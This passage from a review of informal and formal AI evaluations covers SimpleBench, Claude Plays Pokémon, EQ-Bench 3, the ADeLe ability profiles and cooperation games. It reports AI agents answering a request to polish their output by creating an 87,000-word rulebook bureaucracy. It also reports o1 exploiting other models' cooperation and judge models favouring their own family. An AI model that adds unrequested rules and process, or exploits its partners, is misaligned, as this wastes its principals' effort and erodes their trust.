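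The repeated version of the public goods game is stronger evidence of a weakness, since selfish play there hurts the whole group. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. o1 cooperated more when it played with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o cooperated less and less. Groups with two of each ended up cooperating less than half the time. The models knew that future interactions were uncertain, but not how many rounds there would be.

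A difference between the games mostly explains why this seems to contradict Akata and colleagues, who made GPT-4 a better partner by having it think first. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 could raise its own score by taking turns, while in a one-round public goods game a player can raise its own score only by keeping its points. In both cases, thinking moved the model toward the choice that gave it a higher score. However, prediction also slightly increased cooperation between GPT-4 and people in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which doesn't quite fit this explanation. What a model thinks about may therefore matter as well as how long it thinks.

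### Whether "weak social skills" was a fair description

In early 2025, leading models did better than people on several tests of emotions and intentions, so "weak social skills" was the wrong description of what they knew about people. Memorized answers are unlikely to be the main reason for these scores, given the new stories and copyrighted questions. ExploreToM found a real weakness in following complicated events, but most everyday conversations don't require anyone to track an object through a dozen moves.

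The description was partly fair for behaviour. GPT-4 recognised that Lisa probably didn't know about the curtains but wouldn't commit to that answer, and it predicted its partner's next move but didn't act on the prediction. In both cases it had the relevant knowledge and used it after a small change to the question or the instructions. A person who needed such prompting would seem socially awkward, so "unreliable" is a better word than "weak". A single rating for social interaction, such as the OECD's, can't show this difference between knowledge and behaviour.

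The evidence about behaviour was also much weaker. Of the studies covered here, only the Turing test and the debates directly compared models with people in conversation, and the models did well in both. The poor results came from games without human baselines, and the studies used different generations of models. Researchers would have needed to give the same models and the same people both written tests and live tasks to show that models were better at understanding people than at dealing with them.

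### Social skills since early 2025

Language models can pass as human in Finnish, even though researchers thought the language and culture would make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context (2026)* reports a Turing test of 36 games in which the judges' final verdicts were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% of the time and undecided in the rest. With so few games, the true share of correct verdicts could be anywhere from about a third to almost two-thirds. Judges may therefore do somewhat better than chance, but they don't reliably recognize the model.

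Models' social reasoning on written tests still differs from their social reasoning in practice. Recent systems have high estimated social cognition, but in late 2025 GPT-5 made a mistake over Sarah Kim's name that it could have avoided with just an ordinary sense of why someone mentions a name.

Researchers in early 2025 had reason to expect language models to become more persuasive only slowly. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found that increasing model size brought less and less improvement in the persuasiveness of single political messages of about 200 words. It also suggested that conversation, or training a model specifically to persuade, might have a greater effect. Later political experiments fit the suggestion about conversation. According to *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, conversations with an AI advocate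 shifted people's preferences between candidates by more than video advertisements typically do.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also found that models had become more persuasive. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reports trends across models and doesn't rank companies, so its findings can't show whether one company's models are more persuasive than another's.

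The institute also reports that more than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. For these people, how a model affects them over weeks or months matters more than whether it can win a debate or pass as a teenager. The institute's methods include randomized trials of emotional dependence, which measure these effects more directly than a five-minute chat can.

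## Informal tests with trick questions, Pokémon and role-play

In early 2025, many people judged new models using tests built by individuals. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, the best model got 53% right, compared with 84% for a small group of people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet programmed well but got lost in a cave while playing Pokémon. On EQ-Bench 3, models acted out difficult conversations and another language model graded them.

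These tests mattered partly because models were nearing the top scores on the standard ones. Models already outperformed people without special training on most text benchmarks, according to SimpleBench's website, yet users still saw them make silly mistakes. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick complained that the usual tests of intelligence and empathy were designed for humans, and that rewording a question could change a model's score dramatically. lennxa reproduces the passage in *On Jagged AGI*.

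Home-made test questions were also becoming less useful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who tried out each major release of 2024, could fool leading models early that year by asking which weighs more, a pound of bricks or two pounds of feathers. Gemini 1.0 Ultra answered that they weighed the same. By spring 2025, Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *Where frontier language models are today*, simple tricks rarely worked, and those that still fooled models had become "increasingly baroque" and remote from real use.

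### SimpleBench

Philip, who makes the YouTube channel AI Explained, wrote SimpleBench, which is unrelated to Salesforce's SIMPLE. The benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Some questions are about space and time, some are about social situations, and some use wording meant to mislead.

One of the few public questions, from *Simple Bench Public*, is about ice cubes. Beth puts four in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five per minute while an egg is frying in the pan. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute?

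The right answer is zero, because ice doesn't stay whole in a pan hot enough to fry an egg, as anyone who pictures the pan first will see. The arithmetic leads to 11, which is one of the options, because an average of five over four minutes makes 20 cubes, so Beth must have added 11 in the third minute.

Since the wrong options are designed to be tempting, a weak model can do worse than chance. Random guessing would score 16.7%, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. The table shows the main models of early 2025.

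| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 53.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 51.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 46.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.9% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 38.7% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 36.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1 (original) | 30.9% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 27.7% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 22.8% |
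| | Human average | 83.7% |

Each score is an average over five runs, which evens out luck in a model's answers but not in which questions Philip happened to write. With 213 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were level and Claude may have been only slightly behind. In *I spent time testing Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, and o3*, Lee (2025) used different home-made problems and also found o3 best, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a close second.

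The scores of OpenAI's models spanned 30 points, a much wider gap than the one between the best models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. o3-mini, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4.5, which isn't one. Thinking at length didn't reliably help other companies' models either. It raised Claude's score by only 1.5 points, although DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 12 points higher than the company's chat model V3. Longer reasoning presumably doesn't help a model that has already overlooked a key detail, such as the hot pan.

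The human average comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. Philip had claimed in an early version of the *Simple Bench* site that people could score over 90%, so the measured average was lower than expected. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the margin of error on their average would be about eight points either way. Sampling error of that size could not explain the 30-point human lead over o3, though the lead could shrink with a more representative group.

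Philip keeps nearly all the questions private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check the answer key or rerun the test. Epoch AI copies its SimpleBench scores from the official site, and Philip confirmed in the newsletter Signal to Noise that the scores come from Philip alone. The questions aren't fully private, because a company receives them whenever someone runs them on its model.

The gap between models and humans has since almost closed. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in late 2025, and in 2026 SimpleBench listed Claude Fable at 81.9%. The human score is still 1.8 points higher, but it comes from only nine people, far too few to establish such a small difference.

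### Claude Plays Pokémon

In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red, a game from 1996. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and has to win eight badges by beating gym leaders. David Hershey of Anthropic built the project.

Claude received screenshots and text that the scaffold took from the game's memory. It could press buttons or use a navigation tool, and it kept notes because the game was much too long for it to remember everything. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 tried to run away from almost every battle, according to iwirednews' *Anthropic’s AI agent Claude is playing Pokémon* (2025). Claude 3.7 did much better and won the third badge, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an analysis of the first stream. But it was slow even with this help, needing roughly 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym, and none of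 its several runs in early 2025 finished the game.

It got stuck in different places on different runs:

- In Mt. Moon, a cave after the first gym, Claude took to losing battles, a habit that gave *The Blackout Strategy* its title. A player whose creatures have all fainted wakes up at a Pokémon Center. Claude woke up at one near the cave and wrongly concluded that it had found the way through.
- One of its more promising runs ended because it didn't realize that it had to talk to a character called Bill, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*.
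- Another time, it needed to cut down a small tree to reach Route 5. It kept looking for a gatehouse instead, as Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* describes.

One viewer noticed that Claude had written in its notes that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" there was no way through a certain wall. Claude then tried the wall again every time it passed.

Claude had very likely read many guides to Pokémon in training, and Futurism reports that it handled the text and the battles well, but its engineers said that it had trouble making out what was on the screen. A hobbyist who ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on the game reached the same conclusion in *Research Notes*, calling the models' vision of it "Really Bad". Contamination is usually a worry because it can inflate a model's results, but here the models failed even though prior knowledge could only have helped them.

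Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a near-twin of Red, in 2025. A private individual had set up the run, as NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* explains. Google's model looked far better than Anthropic's, but it had a different scaffold, which supplied a text map of the places it had already explored. Such a map removes much of the difficulty for a model that can't see walls properly and forgets where it has been. *On Getting Unstuck*, a 2026 forum post, credits Gemini's win to good scaffolding.

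A fair comparison would require running each model on each scaffold several times, which few people can afford. The hobbyist estimated that getting Claude through Mt. Moon alone might take 50,000 steps and cost $1,500.

Badges are also a poor measure of ability. Hershey told Engadget that a slightly better Claude might beat the whole game, because a player who can't pass one obstacle never reaches the rest. There is no human baseline either. Futurism points out that children have been beating the game for generations, but nobody measured how long they took, how many gave up, or how many asked a friend for help.

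Claude eventually beat the game. *On Getting Unstuck* describes gradual improvement in memory and spatial reasoning, plus some new tools, such as one for saving screenshots. Anthropic then reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished a remake, Pokémon FireRed, from screenshots alone. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, a Pokémon fan reports repeating that run and says that the best models on an earlier academic test with similar conditions had completed only 0.48% of the games. The FireRed run is better evidence of progress than another badge on the original stream would be, because the model had less help from its scaffold.

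### EQ-Bench 3

The peer-reviewed tests of emotional intelligence mostly ask what someone feels or what a person should do. EQ-Bench 3, which Samuel Paech released in 2025, has the model use these skills in practice. It has 45 scenarios, most with three prepared messages, according to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*. In one type, the model takes part in a conversation about a problem such as a relationship conflict or tension at work. It writes down what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before it replies. In the other type, it analyzes a transcript of other people's conversation.

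Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the default judge. It can grade each performance on its own, which costs about $1.50 per model, or compare two models' responses to the same scenario, which costs $10 to $20 and distinguishes better between good models. It compares responses on eight qualities, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the model validates or challenges the person as the scene requires. EQ-Bench converts the results into an Elo rating, as used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the comparisons.

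The judge, a language model, may reward a style, giving high scores to replies full of warm, perceptive phrases that could irritate someone who is upset. Paech cut responses to similar lengths before comparing them, so that none would win just for being longer, and acknowledged that a single judge may be biased in other ways.

Model judges can badly misjudge people's taste. RP-Bench, a later informal test, compared them with 338 human voters. The correlation between the voters' ranking of 20 models and the judges' rankings ranged from −0.31 to −0.07, depending on the method of judging. With only 20 models, even −0.31 could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that judges prefer what people dislike. But the judges' rankings were useless for predicting the voters'. RP-Bench is about role-play for entertainment, and judges may do better with emotional support, where experts agree more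 on what a good answer is.

A model acting as judge may also favor models from its own family. In an example from Paech's instructions for the software, Mistral Medium 3 gives itself 83.7 out of 100 and an older Mistral model 76.8. The newer model may have been better, but these scores can't show whether it was. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference in 20 models, separating it from real differences in quality and from a general preference for certain styles. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Anthropic's models may therefore have had an advantage on EQ-Bench in spring 2025, so a small difference in rating between a Claude model and one from OpenAI or Google is weak evidence of which was better with people.

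This problem is fixable, because EQ-Bench is the most open of the three tests. Anyone can download the code, scenarios and transcripts and run the grading again with another company's model as judge. By default, though, each model plays each scenario only once, and no people have played them for comparison. Public scenarios also make it easier for companies to train for the test, and they have a reason to, now that they advertise their scores. xAI, for example, reported ratings of 1,586 and 1,585 for two versions of Grok 4.1. Those are the only company-submitted scores on LLM Stats' list, so the list can't be used to compare Grok with other companies' models.

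### How common the failures are

A single wrong answer about ice cubes shows that a model can fail in this way, but not how often it fails on that question or similar ones. Like the ARC-AGI-2 team, people who write informal tests tend to keep the questions that models get wrong.

To find out how common a failure is, a tester has to repeat the question and vary it. Simon Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a test that Willison (2026) calls "deeply unscientific". The prompt became so well known that people wondered whether companies were training for it. To check, Dylan Castillo had seven models draw eight animals on six kinds of vehicle, three times each, for a total of 1,008 drawings. If a model had been trained for only the famous prompt, it should do much worse on the other 47 combinations.

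Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did something similar for simple questions in general in *Humanity's First Exam*. They work mostly at Google DeepMind and wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed four times out of four within a group.

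Some drop is to be expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors would score only 88.5%. The best models thus seem to make occasional errors on many questions, with few questions that a model always fails. This weakness differs from the one seen on SimpleBench in early 2025, when o3 was wrong almost half the time. A screenshot of one silly answer is also much less informative now, because the same model would probably get the question right on the next try.

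Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how shocking a failure would be, so their error rates don't apply to everyday use. The types of error are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The best models can now finish Pokémon from screenshots, but their most common mistakes on easy questions are still visual.

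### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

In April 2025, Mollick described o3 and Gemini 2.5 as a form of "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The models were superhuman in some areas, but so unreliable in others that it often took human expertise to tell which was which. In November 2026, Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) used the same label for Claude Fable 5.2, but the gaps had changed. This time Mollick defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged that Fable was "almost" there. Fable's remaining weaknesses were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and had more to do with taste and judgment.

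Mollick had early access to the model and gave it large, open-ended jobs. From a single prompt, it turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although he could find no public instructions for doing so. It also read public agendas from 201 local governments and devised a business that would tell equipment sellers which governments were planning to build parks and water systems. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before the business launched, partly because he worried that it would charge customers for a poor service, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked.

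The weaknesses were clearest when Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick had asked for something fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of web pages and tests. The next was a childish game in which the user had to ring bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after it was pointed out, but never found one unprompted. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or the instructions.

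新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, describes another job that went wrong in a stranger way. Fable and a team of agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, and Mollick told them to stop making new ones and polish those they had. A few days later, he found that they had created a bureaucracy to do this, with an 87,000-word rulebook. Each step may have been competent, but the agents didn't stop at a sensible point.

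All of this is testimony from one experienced user. Mollick picked the tasks, ran most of them once and judged the results knowing that an AI had produced them, and no person did the same tasks for comparison. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Stephen Downes (2026), a researcher in online education, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it, and openly relied on Mollick's honesty. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, retried one small part by adapting Mollick's opening prompt, which asked for the most impressive thing the model could make. In about 15 minutes, on a $20-a-month plan, Fable built a working web page that writes a sentence as DNA and reassembles it from fragments.

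This kind of testimony is good evidence of what Fable can do, since other people can try the games and websites. It is also good for finding flaws that nobody has thought to write a benchmark for, such as an 87,000-word rulebook. It is consistent with Epoch AI's more systematic trial of office work, in which the best models also fell short mainly in judgment.

Informal tests are weak evidence that a model no longer makes simple errors. If a model gets 3% of easy questions wrong, as the best ones did on *Humanity's First Exam*, someone who tries ten of them has a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes.

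## Ability profiles calculated from the demands of each question

A model can get SimpleBench's ice-cube question wrong by miscalculating, failing to account for the hot pan, or failing to identify which details matter, but its score is the same in each case. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is meant to distinguish such causes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint that Nature published in revised form a year later. They rate each question's demands on 18 abilities, then estimate a model's level on each ability from its right and wrong answers.

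In the profiles of 15 models, knowledge rose mainly with model size. Reasoning models did better at logic, at identifying relevant information and at questions about other people's minds. The demand ratings also helped predict which questions a model would get right, even on unfamiliar benchmarks. But the models came from only three families, and the method can make an uneven model look more even than it is.

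### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues took questions from 20 existing benchmarks, on subjects such as olympiad mathematics, chemistry, medical calculations and law-school admission. They left out benchmarks that were easy for models like GPT-4. They also removed questions that looked ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and those where two grading models scored GPT-4o's answer differently. This left 16,108 questions.

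Eleven of the 18 demands are cognitive, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other minds. Five are kinds of knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover other reasons a question may be hard. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each question also has a value for unguessability, the chance that a random guess is wrong. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, this value comes from the number of answer options, so a question with four options gets 75%.

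Each of the 18 demands has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to "5 and above", with three examples per level. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a forum post that builds on the method, quotes some of the examples for spatial reasoning. Copying text without regard to its layout is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. Most of the knowledge rubrics follow the school system, with elementary school at level 1 and graduate study at level 5.

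GPT-4o applied the rubrics to every question, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five co-authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each demand. Three people rated each question, then met to settle their disagreements. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings match exactly and about 0 when they are as scattered as random numbers. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled human ratings averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for applied science. Agreement among the human raters before they met averaged 0.83, so GPT-4o seems to apply the rubrics about as consistently as a person does.

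However, the raters belonged to the team that designed the method, and some questions were beyond their expertise. Their agreement shows that different people using a rubric give a question the same rating, but not that a level-4 question is harder than a level-3 one. The models' results are better evidence that higher-rated questions are harder, since models generally succeeded less often on them.

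### From ratings to ability scores

To score a model on one ability, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by how much of that ability they demand and fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, much as METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so its chance of success fell below about 50% on questions that demanded more than that.

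Most questions demand several abilities at once, which complicates the calculation. One of the medical questions, about a 58-year-old man, is rated 2 for identifying relevant information but 5 for applied science, so a model that fails it may only lack the medical knowledge. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a "dominant slice", which at each level of an ability includes only the questions on which no other demand is higher. For identifying relevant information, this excludes the medical question but includes a question about a population that is rated 2 for that ability and no higher for any other. Questions that demand only one ability would isolate it better, but there are very few of them.

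Unlike an average, an ability score need not change when a test gains more hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the 3,785 questions in its natural-science slice correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would stay the same. The score also uses only one model's answers, whereas factor analysis derives abilities from correlations across many models. The ADeLe Team objects that factor analysis can give different results when the group of models changes.

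Zhou and colleagues illustrate the use of a profile with an imaginary model that has four abilities.

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Fourth ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The model's second ability is two levels below what the question demands, so the model will probably fail, however strong its third ability is. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, because the model's levels average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25. The model would probably have about an even chance if its second ability rose to 4, and a better than even chance if the demand on that ability fell to 1 instead.

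The same logic reveals a weakness in how the method builds profiles. *Tracking AI progress* gives the example of a model that scores 6 in formal science, which includes mathematics, and only 1 in natural science. The model would probably fail a question that demands 4 in formal science and 3 in natural science, because its natural science is too weak. But formal science is the higher demand, so the failure lowers the model's formal-science score, and the method leaves the question out of the natural-science calculation. The model's strongest ability then looks weaker than it is, while its weakest score stays the same. This is a serious flaw for measuring how uneven a model is, and its size depends on how many questions combine demands in this way.

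### Knowledge, size and reasoning

Six of the 15 models were from OpenAI, ranging from the old Babbage and Davinci to GPT-4o and o1. Five were Llama models from Meta, and four were small reasoning models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made these four by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, in this case R1.

Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, with the very large models scoring high and the small and distilled ones lower. But increasing size brought diminishing returns. On nearly every ability, the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored only slightly higher than the second-largest, with 90 billion.

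The reasoning models gained most on logic and mathematics, on identifying relevant information and on modelling other minds. Distilled models with as few as 7 billion parameters showed the same gains, but the small ones did poorly on spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that spatial reasoning may require both a large model and a long chain of thought. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model answered 74.8% of all the questions correctly, compared with 68.3% for Llama-3.1-405B, which is more than twelve times as large.

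Reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per question, while the others were instructed to reason step by step but could write only 2,000. Some of the reasoning models' gain may therefore come from the longer limit. However, o1 ran at its lowest reasoning effort, so its scores probably understate its abilities.

The profiles are weak evidence about differences between companies. The Llama models were all ordinary chat models and the DeepSeek models were all reasoning models, so comparing Meta with DeepSeek amounts to comparing two kinds of model. OpenAI had both kinds, and o1 differed from GPT-4o in much the same way as DeepSeek's models differed from Meta's. The shape of a profile therefore seems to depend more on the type of model than on the company. Zhou and colleagues did not test Claude, Gemini or Grok, so it is unknown whether the same was true of them.

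The finding about social cognition is also less certain than the one about logic. Only about 300 questions tested social cognition, compared with more than 3,000 for logic, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small. In the ADeLe Team's plot of the results, one level of this ability has just 13 questions, so a success rate near 50% at that level would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way.

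Still, the gain is plausible, because writing out the steps should help a model keep track of who believes what. That doesn't mean reasoning models treat people better. o1 kept its points in most of the public goods games that Li and Shirado ran. ADeLe would not have revealed this, because all its questions are written and have a right answer. Very few of them require a model to interact with anyone or adapt as a situation changes.

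### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor estimates its model's chance of success using only a question's 18 ratings and its unguessability, not the question itself.

They compared it with two predictors that use the text of the question. One uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that they trained further for this purpose.

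The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Most people go by the average score on a benchmark, which gets 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of success. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

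| What the predictor had to predict | 19 ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predictor did no better than the trained Llama. It took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting GPT-4o's work in rating the questions, while the Llama predictor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. The ratings predictor did better on unfamiliar material, where the word-embedding predictor did no better than guessing, presumably because it had learned which words went with success on particular benchmarks.

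The ratings also gave more trustworthy probabilities. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predicted chances of success were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for word embeddings and 12 for the trained Llama. Someone deciding whether to give a model a batch of work would probably care about this accuracy at least as much as about AUROC.

The ratings' advantage over the trained Llama depended on the model being predicted, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4o on unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.826 and the trained Llama 0.740. For o1, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.704. The other reasoning models were also harder to predict than GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions difficult enough to make strong models fail. If they are right, the problem has grown, because today's models are far stronger than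 o1.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the Nature version, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure seems to be an AUROC, since GPT-4o's was 0.882 and Llama's 0.870. If so, it doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right, and it applies to new questions from familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC was about 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Llama.

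These results are also only indirect evidence for the ability profiles, because the predictor learns from a model's record on questions with various ratings and doesn't use the 18 ability scores. In their supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that six of the 19 numbers were enough for predictions nearly as good, with losses of 0.01 to 0.03. The rating for other minds contributed least, as expected with so few questions about them. A predictor that received only atypicality, volume and unguessability also did fairly well. Much of the predictability of a model's success therefore comes from how rare, long or guessable a question is, rather than from the kind of thinking it requires.

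### Benchmarks that don't match their labels

The ratings describe benchmarks as well as models, so they can show whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways a benchmark can fail. First, it may require abilities it isn't meant to test. For example, a set of questions from Chinese civil-service exams is meant to measure logical reasoning but also demands a lot of knowledge and several other abilities, so a low score could reflect a weakness in any of them. Second, its questions may all be about equally hard, in which case it can't show how far a model's ability extends. Several benchmarks on reasoning about time have this problem.

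The ADeLe Team later scored 14 benchmarks on the overlap between the abilities each is supposed to measure and those it actually measures. SciBench, a set of university science problems, had the highest overlap, at 40%. The olympiad benchmark OmniMath had 33%, and nine of the 14 had 0%, including one called "Reasoning".

A benchmark can score 0% even if its questions require plenty of logic, because they may not cover a wide enough range of difficulty. Some of the samples were also small, with 56 questions for "Reasoning" and 33 for a data analysis benchmark. Zhou and colleagues had removed more than a quarter of the questions they first collected, which may have narrowed the range in some benchmarks. The scores are a good reason to check what a benchmark contains before trusting its name, but not to discard nine benchmarks.

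Three other features can distort a score without changing the ability that a question requires. Contamination inflates a model's score, multiple-choice answers allow lucky guesses, and adding more of the same work makes a task harder. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, because errors compound as they do in an agent's long tasks, but it requires no more skill at arithmetic. Atypicality, unguessability and volume are meant to detect these three effects, respectively.

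Differences in how demanding the tests are may also explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. For the Nature version, Zhou and colleagues examined 20 more benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on the less demanding tests and below 15% on the more demanding ones. Two research teams could therefore report their results correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Microsoft reasonably concludes in its summary that AI systems can reason "only up to a point", though that point keeps rising as newer models score higher on the same scales.

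### The Nature version and newer models

The Nature version is dated 2026, but its main profiles cover the same 15 models and the same 16,108 questions. Its additions mostly test the method. Besides adding the extra reasoning benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues had two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama, rate questions in place of GPT-4o. They also compared their 18 abilities with other ways of classifying questions, such as Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals, from remembering facts to evaluating arguments.

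The ADeLe Team has since written that the initial choice of abilities isn't very important, as long as researchers test how well it predicts results. Good predictions therefore show that these 18 abilities are a useful way to divide up what a model can do, but not that they are the correct way.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the article's conclusion, which describes the method as "comprehensive, scalable and standardising". "Comprehensive" is too strong for a set of text-only questions with little on social skills and nothing on using tools. The ADeLe Team is more modest about the first version and has called for new versions because much more powerful models and agents have come out since.

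*Tracking AI progress* profiles 21 newer models with the original questions, still without Claude, and finds steady improvement on every ability. At least one model now scores above 5 on each ability. Scores for volume rise in a nearly straight line, and each level of volume stands for roughly ten times as much human time as the level below it. This fits METR's finding that the length of tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

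Scores above 5 are much less reliable than those below, because no question has a rating higher than 5. If a model still gets most level-5 questions right, its 50% point is above 5 and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Zhou and colleagues assume that every model would fail completely at level 20, and the fit gives this assumption as much weight as all the model's real answers combined. Small differences between the best models' scores therefore mean very little.

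### Whether a level means the same for every ability

A profile with a 5 in knowledge and a 3 in logic is uneven only if the levels are comparable across abilities. Zhou and colleagues designed them to be comparable using a rule of thumb that each step up should mean about a tenth as many people could answer, so roughly one person in a thousand would get a level-4 question right. They didn't test this on people, and one of their examples casts doubt on it. They suggest that a classic false-belief story might rate a 4 for modelling other minds, but the people in Strachan and colleagues' study gave almost perfect answers to such stories.

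Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to work out how hard each level is for people. They took questions with known human results from school assessments and reasoning tests, then had language models estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. The effect of moving up one level varied widely by ability. The share of people who succeed fell by a factor of about 5 for knowledge, 1.7 for quantitative reasoning and 32 for volume. Between level 2 and level 4, the share would therefore fall about 26-fold for knowledge but only threefold for quantitative reasoning.

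On these figures, a model that rises from 2 to 4 on both abilities has passed far more people in knowledge than in quantitative reasoning, although its profile looks even. Romero and colleagues conclude that current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in their other abilities. But their estimates of the world population's abilities are unreliable. When they checked the method on TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the models' estimates fit the real results moderately well for countries such as the United States and England. For another group, which included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, the estimates had almost no relationship to the real results.

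*Tracking AI progress* uses the school results directly instead of these estimates. It takes 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds and constructs an imaginary student who answers a question correctly whenever at least 20% of real students did. This student stands in for someone near the top fifth. Leading models overtook the imaginary student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of abilities for which there was enough data. The comparison is approximate because real students sometimes miss easy questions and solve hard ones. By early 2025, it was also more interesting to compare models with adults than with schoolchildren.

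Neither approach helps much with social skills. Romero and colleagues had so few questions about other minds at the higher levels of demand that their fitted line sloped the wrong way, as if people found the more demanding questions easier.

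## Profiles judged against human abilities

In November 2024, an international group of experts rated the best AI systems 3 out of 5 for language but only 2 for social interaction. Two studies from 2026, however, found that social ability was among models' strongest abilities. All three assessments covered abilities that psychologists study in people, but they defined social ability differently and measured it against different standards.

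### The OECD's five-level scales

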